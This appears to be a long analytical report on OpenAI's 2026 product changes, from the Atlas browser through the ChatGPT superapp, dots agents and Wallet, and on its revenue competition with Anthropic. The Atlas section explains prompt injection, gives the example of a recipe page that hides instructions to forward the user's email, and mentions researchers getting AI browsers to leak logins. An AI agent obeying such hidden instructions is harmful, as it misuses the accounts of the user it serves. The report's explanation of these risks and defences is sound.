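Most of OpenAI's decisions in March 2026 ended or shrank a product, but one led to a new product, the superapp. OpenAI released it on July 9, 2026, as a new version of the ChatGPT desktop app that combined the chatbot, Codex and a web browser. A month later, OpenAI shut down Atlas, the separate browser it had launched in October 2025. Atlas's agent could act only on web pages, and by then OpenAI had an agent that could also use the files and programs on a person's computer.

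### How Atlas worked

OpenAI released Atlas for Mac on October 21, 2025. It looked much like other browsers and ran on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google's Chrome, according to The Keyword. Each new tab had a single box for web addresses and questions to ChatGPT.

Users could also open ChatGPT in a sidebar next to any page and ask about what they were reading, without having to copy the text or take a screenshot first as they would in an ordinary browser. If they turned on "browser memories", ChatGPT kept key details from the sites they visited. They could then ask it, for example, to find and summarise all the job advertisements they had looked at the week before. Users could delete these memories or hide particular sites from ChatGPT. OpenAI did not train its models on the pages they visited unless they agreed, as it explained in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

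Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans could also use agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicked and typed in the browser for them. Someone planning a dinner party could give it a recipe, and it would find a grocery shop, fill a basket and place the order. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the user could watch, take over or press a red stop button.

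The agent could act in any account the user was logged into, which made it useful but also risky. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, a recipe page might contain invisible instructions to open the user's email and forward a message.

To limit the damage such an attack could do, OpenAI prevented the agent from downloading files, running code in the browser or opening other programs, and made it pause on banks' websites unless the user was watching. OpenAI still warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. The developer Simon Willison wrote that the risks felt "insurmountably high", as Oreskovic (2025) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*. His caution was reasonable, since by July 2026 researchers had tricked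 six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking login details, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026).

### Why did OpenAI want a browser?

OpenAI wanted people to start with ChatGPT instead of Google when they went online. Google owns the most popular browser, Chrome, and the most popular search engine. A question typed into Chrome normally goes to Google's search engine, while Atlas sent it to ChatGPT. Oreskovic reported that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 3.6% on the news and closed down 2.2%. OpenAI had apparently been preparing for some time, since it hired the Chrome engineer Darin Fisher in 2024, as Willison noted in a blog post also titled *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

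A browser would also give ChatGPT information beyond what users type or upload, such as what they read, compare and buy. OpenAI said this context would help it build a "super-assistant" that understood the user's world.

To benefit from any of this, OpenAI had to persuade people to change browsers, which most people rarely do. At launch, OpenAI promised versions for Windows and phones "soon", but Atlas still ran only on Macs in March 2026.

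Usage figures for Atlas are scarce. The closest evidence concerns ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI introduced before Atlas and then built into it. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) reports that agent mode lost most of its users because people did not know what it was for. This suggests little demand for the feature that most distinguished Atlas from Chrome, although some people may have used Atlas only for its sidebar.

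Sottiaux, who by June 2026 had moved from running Codex to leading OpenAI's core products, told WIRED that OpenAI's first agents had come "too early". The models made too many mistakes, so OpenAI had to restrict what the agents could do, as the magazine reported in *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*. His explanation fits the reported loss of users, because it is hard to find a use for an agent that can do very little.

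### How OpenAI's superapp differs from WeChat

The word "superapp" usually refers to Asian apps such as WeChat and Alipay, which combine messaging, payments, food delivery and taxis. Western companies have mostly failed to copy them, partly because people in the United States and Europe are used to switching between specialised apps, according to Fortune (2026).

WeChat grew by letting other companies build "mini programs", small apps that open inside WeChat without installation. There were about 580,000 of them after a year and more than a million after 22 months, according to *OpenAI Is Becoming an Operating System* in the newsletter aiproem.

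OpenAI's superapp combines ways of working with a computer more than it combines services. To get a taxi in WeChat, a person opens the taxi company's mini program and taps through its screens. In OpenAI's design, the person would tell ChatGPT where they had to be and when, and an agent would choose how to arrange the trip. The agent might write a short program, contact another company's software directly or use a website, without the user needing to know which.

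WeChat and Alipay also own the payment systems that many of their services depend on. WIRED pointed out that Americans already have Gmail, credit cards and the payment app Venmo, so OpenAI has to connect to those. OpenAI doesn't have to replace them, but the companies that run them can block its agents or change the terms.

People used the word "superapp" for OpenAI's plans before the March 2026 refocus. In October 2025, OpenAI let other companies put apps inside ChatGPT. Palazzolo and Perloff described this in *OpenAI's Walled-Garden Moment* as an attempt to build a superapp, much like Facebook's attempt 15 years earlier. In March 2026, OpenAI used the word more narrowly for a merger of three of its own products.

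### How did the plan grow between March and June?

According to Méndez and Dey (2026), in *OpenAI plans desktop ‘superapp’ to streamline user experience*, OpenAI confirmed the plan on March 19, the day the Wall Street Journal reported it. Simo had explained in her memo that the merger was a way to stop maintaining too many separate apps. OpenAI planned to merge the desktop apps in stages and leave the phone app unchanged. Anthropic already had a similar desktop app, which combined its chatbot with Claude Code and Cowork.

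By June the plan was much broader. In an article that Ars Technica republished as *Chat is dead*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT's biggest overhaul since its launch, starting with the website and phone apps. New prompts would direct people to coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as Canva and Booking.com. OpenAI planned to remove the prompts later, because it expected its models to work out by themselves what a user wanted.

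The title quotes an unnamed senior employee. The quote was an exaggeration, since ChatGPT had almost a billion users and most of them used it to chat. But most ChatGPT users paid nothing, whereas most Codex users paid. OpenAI's executives increasingly saw ChatGPT as a way to introduce people to products that earned more.

In *OpenAI's planned 'superapp' gets closer as one employee says 'chat is dead'*, Wheatley (2026) called the plan "a packaging and revenue play" without important new capabilities. Sottiaux partly confirmed this when he told WIRED that much of what ChatGPT users would get was already in the Codex app. But most ChatGPT users had never opened an app for programmers, so the packaging could matter a great deal to them.

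Sottiaux told the Financial Times that OpenAI was building towards a personal agent that could help "across everything in your life", on a phone, on a computer or in the car. Three months earlier, the plan had been to merge three desktop programs.

### What did OpenAI release on July 9?

OpenAI built the new app from Codex. An update turned the Codex desktop app into the new ChatGPT app, and OpenAI renamed the old ChatGPT app "ChatGPT Classic", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The new app ran on Mac and Windows.

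The app had three modes in one window. Chat was for questions, Codex was for programming, and the new ChatGPT Work was for longer office tasks. Work used the same technology as Codex and a new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI said Work could keep working on a complex project for hours. All three modes were available in the desktop app on every plan, including the free one. On the website and phones, OpenAI offered Work only to paying customers, starting with Pro, Enterprise and education plans.

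Several tools let ChatGPT do more than write answers:

- A built-in browser opened websites, logged into accounts and downloaded files. A separate browser on OpenAI's servers let agents work remotely.
- Plugins connected ChatGPT to services such as Slack, Gmail, SharePoint and Salesforce. ChatGPT could choose a plugin itself, or the user could name one after an "@" sign.
- Scheduled Tasks ran a job once, at regular times or when something happened, such as the arrival of an email.
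- On desktop computers, ChatGPT could read local files. With a feature called Computer Use, it could also click and type in other programs.
- Sites turned the results into a small website or web app that the user could share.

These tools removed several of the limits OpenAI had placed on Atlas's agent, which could not download files or open other programs. They also meant that a successful prompt injection could do more damage. OpenAI added a check called Auto-review, in which one of its models examines important actions in connected services before they happen. Companies could also decide which tools and information their employees' agents could use.

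### An example of an office task

Suppose an accountant has to explain why a department spent more than its budget in June. With an ordinary chatbot, the accountant would have to find the figures, paste them in and copy the answer into a presentation. In ChatGPT Work, the task might go like this:

1. The accountant asks for a spreadsheet that compares June's spending with the budget, and five slides on the largest differences.
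2. ChatGPT divides the job into steps. It finds the budget in SharePoint through a plugin and opens a folder of invoices on the accountant's computer.
3. It notices that one supplier's bill has doubled. It searches the team's Slack messages for a reason and looks up the supplier's current prices in the built-in browser.
4. It asks whether an invoice dated June 30 belongs in June or July, and the accountant answers.
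5. It makes the spreadsheet and the slides. The accountant checks the numbers and approves sending them to the head of the department.
6. The accountant sets up a Scheduled Task that prepares the same report every month.

The accountant still has to check the result. If ChatGPT misses an invoice in the second step, the slides may contain a convincing explanation of a wrong number. OpenAI reported that its finance team had cut month-end work and forecasting from days to hours, and that ChatGPT also helped verify the results. It did not say how much time people spent checking or how many errors they found.

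### How OpenAI charges for the work

Each plan includes a certain amount of ChatGPT Work use, and longer tasks use up more of it, as in Codex. Companies can set spending limits for teams or individuals, and employees can ask for extra credits by explaining what they need them for.

A task can use far more tokens than a chat. Suppose answering a question takes 1,000 tokens, 500 read and 500 written. The budget report might take 40 steps. If the model rereads 20,000 tokens of documents and earlier results at each step and writes another 500, it processes 820,000 tokens, as many as 820 questions. The cost does not rise quite as steeply, because reading is cheaper than writing and OpenAI can store text the model has already processed. But one fixed price for unlimited tasks would still be risky for OpenAI.

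In September OpenAI added a $500 plan for heavy users, with 25 times as much use as Plus, according to 凤凰网's list of that month's announcements. Plus costs $20, so these customers get no discount for quantity, though they do get access to a faster service.

### What did Atlas users lose?

OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on the day it released the superapp and gave users a month to leave. Atlas was due to stop working on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after its launch. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI wrote that it was ending Atlas completely because browsers need constant security updates and it did not want people to keep using one that might stop receiving them.

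When people installed Atlas, they could import bookmarks, saved passwords and history from their old browser, but leaving was harder. They could export their bookmarks to a file and load it into another browser, but OpenAI told them to save important open tabs and pages from their history themselves. They also had to log into websites again, because their active sessions did not transfer. Their ChatGPT conversations were unaffected.

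For most people this was probably an inconvenience, but those who used Atlas as their main browser and did not hear about the deadline could have lost their bookmarks.

### Was Atlas killed or moved?

OpenAI divided Atlas's functions between two other products, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026). The ChatGPT app had the new browser, and a Chrome extension let people ask ChatGPT about the page they were reading or start a longer task from it. The article pointed out that OpenAI had planned the merger since March, and it disagreed with the many headlines that said OpenAI had killed Atlas. Some people on social media had also added Atlas to a list of failures that included Sora and adult mode.

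The Next Web used "killing" in its headline but called the change more of a reshuffle than a retreat. James Sun of OpenAI thanked users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" and said the new features drew on what the company had learned from them.

Engadget is right about Atlas's functions. People could still ask about a web page or have an agent use it for them, and the new agent could do more than the old one. In this respect, OpenAI absorbed Atlas into the superapp, unlike Sora, whose function it stopped offering.

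But OpenAI gave up an important part of its original aim, which was for Atlas to replace Chrome as the place where people start online. The ChatGPT app's browser has tabs, a password manager and autofill, but OpenAI presented it mainly as a tool for getting work done. For everyday browsing, OpenAI suggested that Atlas users move their bookmarks to a browser "such as Chrome" and install OpenAI's extension. This sent some of them back to Google, which also makes Gemini and controls what extensions in Chrome may do.

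OpenAI had good reasons to accept this. Few people seem to have wanted an agent that worked only in a browser, and maintaining a complete browser takes constant effort. Many office tasks, including the budget report above, also need files and programs that a browser agent cannot reach. Codex could already use them and was gaining users quickly. OpenAI has not said which reason mattered most, but together they explain why it built the browser into Codex's app instead of building Codex into the browser.

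### Agents that keep working

OpenAI announced more than 20 products and features at its developer conference on September 29, 2026. The main addition to ChatGPT was "dots", personal agents with ongoing responsibilities. A user of ChatGPT Work normally gives it a task or a schedule, but a dot also looks for things to do. For example, it might detect that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It might also find that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and request a refund once the user approves.

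Each dot has its own computer in OpenAI's data centres, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is closed. OpenAI also introduced Space, where people and dots share files and work on them together. Space has its own editors for documents, spreadsheets and slides. *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) compared Space to a combination of Slack, Notion and Google Drive.

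Some of the changes made ChatGPT more like WeChat. Other companies could build complete apps inside ChatGPT, and ChatGPT could recommend them during conversations. OpenAI told developers that they could reach all of ChatGPT's weekly users this way. Subscribers could also use their ChatGPT allowance in the products of 16 partner companies.

OpenAI moved Codex to the cloud so that developers could start a task on one device and continue it on another. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was nearly as powerful as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Its new Decisions API let companies have a model choose quickly from a fixed list of answers, such as "approve" or "reject".

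In *Vibe Check*, a review for the technology newsletter Every, Shipper (2026) found dots useful but unreliable. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned that the new time would clash with a meeting request Shipper had not read. But the dot also lost messages, had trouble with permissions and often failed to connect to the app's browser. Shipper and the dot became confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate conversation. Shipper advised most people to wait a week or two, and worried that so many additions could take away the simplicity that had made Codex good.

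### Payments and wider access

On November 13 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay for things. Instant Checkout required each shop to connect to OpenAI's system. With Wallet, the agent can pay through a shop's existing system, using a substitute number so that it never has the user's card details. The user reviews the order and approves every purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

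This avoids having to persuade shops to join one by one, but shops can still refuse, and some ban AI agents from their sites (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI also relies on American Express, Mastercard and Visa to handle the payments, so Wallet gives it much less control than WeChat and Alipay have.

At first, only subscribers to Pro and one of the business plans could use dots. Altman explained that dots needed a lot of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to learn how people used them (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Pro cost at least $100 a month (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026).

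On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers at no extra charge and made them available in Europe, where regulatory approval had taken longer. The company said more efficient models made the wider access possible. It also redesigned the phone app for Plus and Pro subscribers, adding a tab for dots and a view where users can follow, redirect or stop the dots' work. Plus subscribers in the US also received Wallet.

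Ortiz had rarely found agents helpful before but was "amazed" by what a dot noticed without being asked. Ortiz's review is more favourable than Shipper's from two months earlier, perhaps because OpenAI had fixed some of the bugs. But they are only two reviewers, and both write about technology for a living, so they may be more patient with new tools than most people.

### Did OpenAI deliver what it promised?

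| Promise | Made in | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas for Windows and phones | October 2025 | Still only on Macs in March; OpenAI then replaced Atlas |
| One desktop app for ChatGPT, Codex and browsing | March 2026 | Released in July, for Windows as well as Mac |
| A simpler set of products | March 2026 | Fewer separate apps, but more features in the main one |
| A redesign of ChatGPT on phones | June 2026 | Released in December for Plus and Pro |
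| A personal agent for work and private life | June 2026 | Dots, but not on the free or Go plans |
| An app that works out what the user wants | June 2026, for later | Partly: ChatGPT can choose plugins, but dots have their own tab |

OpenAI delivered the merger in less than four months. It also made progress on the internal problem that Simo and Brockman had described, as Codex, ChatGPT Work and dots now run on the same harness, which OpenAI published in September for other developers to use.

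Users now have one app instead of three, but it contains chats, Work, Codex, dots, Space, Sites, plugins and other companies' apps. Having everything in one window saves some copying, but Shipper's trouble with the three places where the dot could work suggests that people still have to understand how the parts fit together.

The promise that ordinary people would start using agents is the hardest to judge. In July, more than five million people used Codex each week, over a million of them for work outside software development. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users, so only about one in 200 used Codex. Work should have raised the share of people using agents, since it offered one to people who would never have installed a coding tool.

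Dots could raise it further, but only paying customers can use them. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), but some were on the Go plan, which does not include dots. To offer such an agent to everyone else, OpenAI would have to make it much cheaper to run or find another way to pay for it.

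## What does OpenAI sell to businesses, and how does it compare with Anthropic?

OpenAI sells businesses accounts for their employees, access to its models, the coding agent Codex, and Frontier, its platform for running agents. Many employers already pay for the heavy agent use that OpenAI cannot yet afford to give its free users. In 2026 business revenue grew faster than consumer revenue, and by August it was larger. Anthropic's revenue was still much higher in the third quarter, at about $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion.

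### What does a company buy?

Companies pay a fixed monthly price for seats and a price per token for the API. Doubling usage doubles an API bill but adds nothing to the price of seats until employees reach the plan's limits. Each plan also includes a certain amount of Codex use, and companies can buy more.

OpenAI's API customers include Cursor, which makes its own coding tool. OpenAI therefore earns money from a company that competes with Codex.

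Frontier is for companies that want agents to work across several departments. Dresser wrote that customers wanted agents with knowledge of the company, access to its systems and "the right permissions and controls". For example, an insurer could let an agent that handles car claims read policies and repair estimates, but not employees' files. The insurer could also let the agent pay claims of up to $500 and require a person to approve anything larger.

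Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as Frontier customers, and argued that competing products kept agents inside a single program. According to Sacra, Anthropic has since begun testing Claude Managed Agents, a service in which developers choose an agent's tools and permissions and Anthropic runs the agent's longer tasks.

### Who helps OpenAI sell to companies?

Large companies often keep their records in old systems that do not work well together, and somebody has to connect AI agents to them. OpenAI has recruited McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to do this work. The consulting firms already know many of the customers' systems and have far more people to send than OpenAI does. But customers must pay the consultants as well as OpenAI, and the consultants can recommend another company's models for the next project.

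The possible venture with private equity firms, which Lightcap took on in April, could bring OpenAI dozens of customers through one agreement, because a private equity firm owns many companies and can press all of them to cut costs. These customers' purchases would be weaker evidence that OpenAI had the best product, because their owner would have a stake in the choice.

OpenAI also works with Amazon Web Services, Databricks and Snowflake, where many companies store their data. OpenAI and Amazon are building a "Stateful Runtime Environment" that keeps an agent's context and earlier work. Without something like this, a developer's software may have to resend the whole history to the model at every step. Selling through Amazon also lets OpenAI reach companies that do not use Microsoft's cloud.

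### Why coding agents earn more than chat

Employers can afford to pay much more for an agent than most individuals would pay for a chatbot. Suppose a programmer costs a company $12,000 a month and uses $600 worth of an agent's work, the price of 30 ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. The company breaks even if the agent saves 5% of the programmer's time, or about eight hours a month.

The company can also check more easily whether the agent is worth the money, because programmers can run and test its code, and managers can count the faults it fixed. *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, argues that this makes technology managers more willing to approve the spending. Counting can mislead them, though, since an agent may write a lot of code that customers never needed.

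Agents also use far more tokens than chat does. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) analysed how people used Codex in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

The increase was even larger inside OpenAI. In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. These figures show how much an office worker can use when cost is not a concern, but they are a poor guide to what customers will do, because OpenAI's employees do not pay for their tokens and work for the company that makes the tool. OpenAI also employed or paid the paper's authors.

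Heavy use also raises OpenAI's costs, so OpenAI gains only if customers pay enough for the extra tokens.

### How fast did Codex grow?

OpenAI's published figures show Codex growing from a small product into one with millions of users, but what they count changed in July.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | About 0.6 million | Codex |
| March | More than 2 million | Codex |
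| April 8 | 3 million | Codex |
| June 2 | More than 5 million | Codex |
| Mid-July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| July 21 | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | 20 million | Probably both |
| September 29 | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

Codex gained a desktop app in February. By June, knowledge workers outside software development made up about 20% of its users. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

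In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and put it in the same app as Codex. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that the two products reached a combined 8 million users within days. 鲍 reported in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* that the total was 10 million a week later.

字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not explain how many of these people were new or what counted as active use. Some may have been ChatGPT users who tried the new mode once because it was now in their app. OpenAI also encouraged people to use more by lifting a limit on how much subscribers could use in five hours, and by renewing everyone's allowance when the products reached 6 million and 8 million users.

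The head of Codex announced that Codex alone had 20 million users in August, but internal data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (虎嗅, 2026) reports both accounts. The figure more likely covers both products, because OpenAI had been combining them since July.

The latest total, from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), equals about one in 34 of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI said at the same time that 2.5 million businesses used its products, up from more than two million in August. Neither figure shows how many heavy users have employers who pay for their access. 虎嗅 noted in August that there was no public data on how many Codex users had become valuable business customers.

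The July growth was also expensive to support, because traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours and OpenAI had to find extra computing capacity. Anthropic reacted within hours of OpenAI announcing 7 million users. It extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised the weekly limits on Claude Code by 50%, 董 reported. Customers of both companies got more work for their money.

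### Did consumer revenue slow down?

Business customers provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in April and over half by August. In November, Brockman said they provided the bulk of it (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

The business share of a company's revenue can rise even when total revenue falls. If a company earns $60 from consumers and $40 from businesses, the business share rises to half if business revenue grows to $60 or if consumer revenue falls to $40. Total revenue grows by $20 in the first case and shrinks by $20 in the second.

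OpenAI's third quarter was much closer to the first case. Total revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion, while consumer revenue rose 20%. If consumers and businesses had each provided half of second-quarter revenue, consumer revenue would have grown from about $3.4 billion to $4 billion, and business revenue from about $3.4 billion to $6 billion. Business revenue would then have grown by almost 80% and reached 60% of the total.

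Friar's figures from August are consistent with this. Annualised enterprise revenue rose 50% from the start of the quarter and total annualised revenue rose 35%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. If enterprise revenue was half of the total at the start of the quarter, other revenue grew by about 20%.

In the spring, however, weak consumer growth may have caused part of the increase in the business share. OpenAI's total revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter. If the business share rose from 42% to 48% in those three months, consumer revenue grew about 6%. These shares are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published the exact figures.

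### What the price cuts did to margins

By mid-2026, many companies were worried about their AI bills. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Altman called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

Some customers moved work to cheaper models whose weights anyone can download, including Chinese ones. The Next Web reported that OpenAI responded by cutting the prices of two recent models. In a report published by The Straits Times, Bloomberg called the cuts "aggressive" and listed them among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery.

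A price cut reduces the profit on a given amount of work by a larger percentage than it reduces the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 for work that costs OpenAI $50 in computing, so OpenAI keeps $50. If OpenAI lowers the price by 20%, it receives $80 and keeps $30, and the customer has to buy about 67% more to bring OpenAI back to $50. If OpenAI's costs also fall by 20%, as the cost of serving answers did with the help of one of its models, it keeps $40 and the customer has to buy only 25% more.

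OpenAI's adjusted operating loss shrank relative to revenue in the third quarter, so the cuts did not stop its finances from improving. But that measure also includes research and salary costs, which do not rise automatically with sales, so OpenAI could have earned less on each token and still reported a better overall margin.

The price cuts were probably hard to avoid, because API customers can switch models fairly easily and OpenAI was trying to win customers from Anthropic. The lower prices may have kept OpenAI from losing revenue, which comparing margins before and after the cuts would not show.

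### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic had much less revenue than OpenAI until 2026, but it concentrated on customers who pay for what they use. In 2025 about $3.8 billion of its almost $4.6 billion in revenue came from usage-based charges, and only $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026). When customers began giving agents long tasks, its revenue could rise without new customers.

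Claude Code was a large part of this growth. Its annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $6 billion at the end of March and more than $14 billion in June, Huxiu reported. The June figure was less than a third of Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue. The rest came from other sources, including developers who used Claude in their own products.

| Period | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue |
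|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic's figures up to June come from its listing documents, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The third-quarter figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from its second-quarter figure and the reported growth of 18% that quarter. Journalists reported OpenAI's quarterly results after seeing documents or speaking to people with knowledge of them, so they are less certain than Anthropic's, which the company had to file with the regulator.

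Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and passed OpenAI's. In the third quarter, the two companies grew at almost the same rate, 47% for Anthropic and nearly 50% for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue stayed at about 1.7 times OpenAI's, but the gap widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion.

Anthropic was also much closer to making a profit. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Anthropic has far fewer free users to pay for, and its revenue has grown faster than its computing costs, which went from 251% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

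Anthropic had an operating loss in its third quarter, but it reported an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which would be a profit of about $2.5 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out enough costs to turn the loss into a profit.

Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of its large customers can reduce their spending at any time, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. But Anthropic has promised to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that these commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

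OpenAI has commitments of this kind too, but much of its revenue comes from about 100 million paying users, and losing any one of them makes almost no difference. As it earns more from large companies, it will depend more on a few big buyers, as Anthropic does.

### Would the same accounting close the gap?

OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙's summary of Reuters reporting. The dispute is about sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which collect the customer's money and keep part of it.

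Suppose a hospital buys $100 worth of AI through a cloud company that keeps $16, and the computing costs $40. The $16 is close to the average share Anthropic paid its partners in 2025, but the $40 is invented.

| | Anthropic's method | OpenAI's method for some partner sales |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital pays | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Partner's share, as an expense | $16 | None |
| Computing | $40 | $40 |
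| Left over | $44 | $44 |

Both companies keep $44 from the same sale, but Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and OpenAI reports $84. Anthropic's reported revenue is therefore 19% higher, while its margin is lower, at 44% compared with OpenAI's 52%.

Accountants choose between the methods based on who is selling to the customer. Anthropic considers itself the seller because it sets the price and is responsible for the service, and it treats the cloud company as a distributor. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said that neither method was necessarily wrong and that two companies with the same business could reach different conclusions (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026)).

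The difference affects a lot of Anthropic's sales, since cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). But the partners keep only part of that money. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. Anthropic paid its partners about $351 million in 2025, or just under 8% of its revenue, which supports this estimate.

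OpenAI is right that billions of dollars are involved, at least on an annualised basis. Anthropic reported revenue of $65 billion a year for the end of July, and 6% to 10% of that is about $4 billion to $6.5 billion. But without that share, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would still be more than $15 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Anthropic would also have passed OpenAI in the second quarter under either method.

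### Are customers moving from Claude Code to Codex?

Figures from TickerTrends, a data-tracking company quoted by 虎嗅, suggest that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10, while Claude Code grew 5.2%. The 虎嗅 article reported that Claude Code had grown quickly from February to June and slowed in July, and suggested that it had already won over most of the developers who were easy to persuade.

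However, percentages make a smaller product look better. Gaining 2 million users is 20% growth for a tool that had 10 million, but only 5% for one that had 40 million. The four weeks also came soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and loosened its limits, so some of the new users may only have been trying Codex out. Many developers use both tools, and the growth rate doesn't show how many people switched and how many added a second subscription.

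Surveys of business customers have other problems. Menlo Ventures, which estimated that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in 2025, was an investor in Anthropic. Payment records from a fixed group of companies would be better evidence because they would show which companies had started, stopped or increased their spending, but they would miss employees who use free or personal accounts at work.

Revenue figures are the best available check on whether Codex is overtaking Claude Code, and they only partly support the idea. OpenAI's growth sped up in the third quarter while Anthropic's slowed, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, compared with $3.3 billion for OpenAI. If many companies were leaving Claude, the effect was not yet visible in Anthropic's revenue.

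### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, a little over three weeks after it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO in history. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The shares rose even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows.

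The listing gave Anthropic more money to spend on computing and on competing with OpenAI for customers, though it already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The filing also allowed existing shareholders to sell some of their shares, and Anthropic does not receive the proceeds from those sales.

At the closing price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion, or about 25 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its revenue on the same measure. Investors in OpenAI were paying more for each dollar of revenue, even though the company was growing at about the same rate as Anthropic and losing far more money. They may have expected OpenAI's 1.2 billion users to become more valuable. However, a private company also agrees its valuation with a few chosen investors, while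 anyone could buy or sell Anthropic's shares.

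## How much financial pressure was OpenAI under, and has it eased?

The pressure on OpenAI eased in one respect during 2026, because by the third quarter it was losing less money for each dollar of revenue. But its total losses were still growing, and it expected to spend $45 billion more cash that year than it took in. OpenAI held more than $130 billion at the end of September, so it was not about to run out, but it had agreed to buy computing that would cost several times that amount. By December it was having trouble raising more money from investors.

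### What did OpenAI earn and lose?

OpenAI does not publish its accounts, so most of its results became public through leaks. Where's Your Ed At obtained the audited figures for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. 龙 summarised the figures for the first quarter of 2026 from documents for shareholders in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. The Next Web reported the second quarter's operating loss, and Dina (2026) reported the third quarter's in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

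| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Costs | Operating loss | Adjusted operating loss | Net loss | Cash burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
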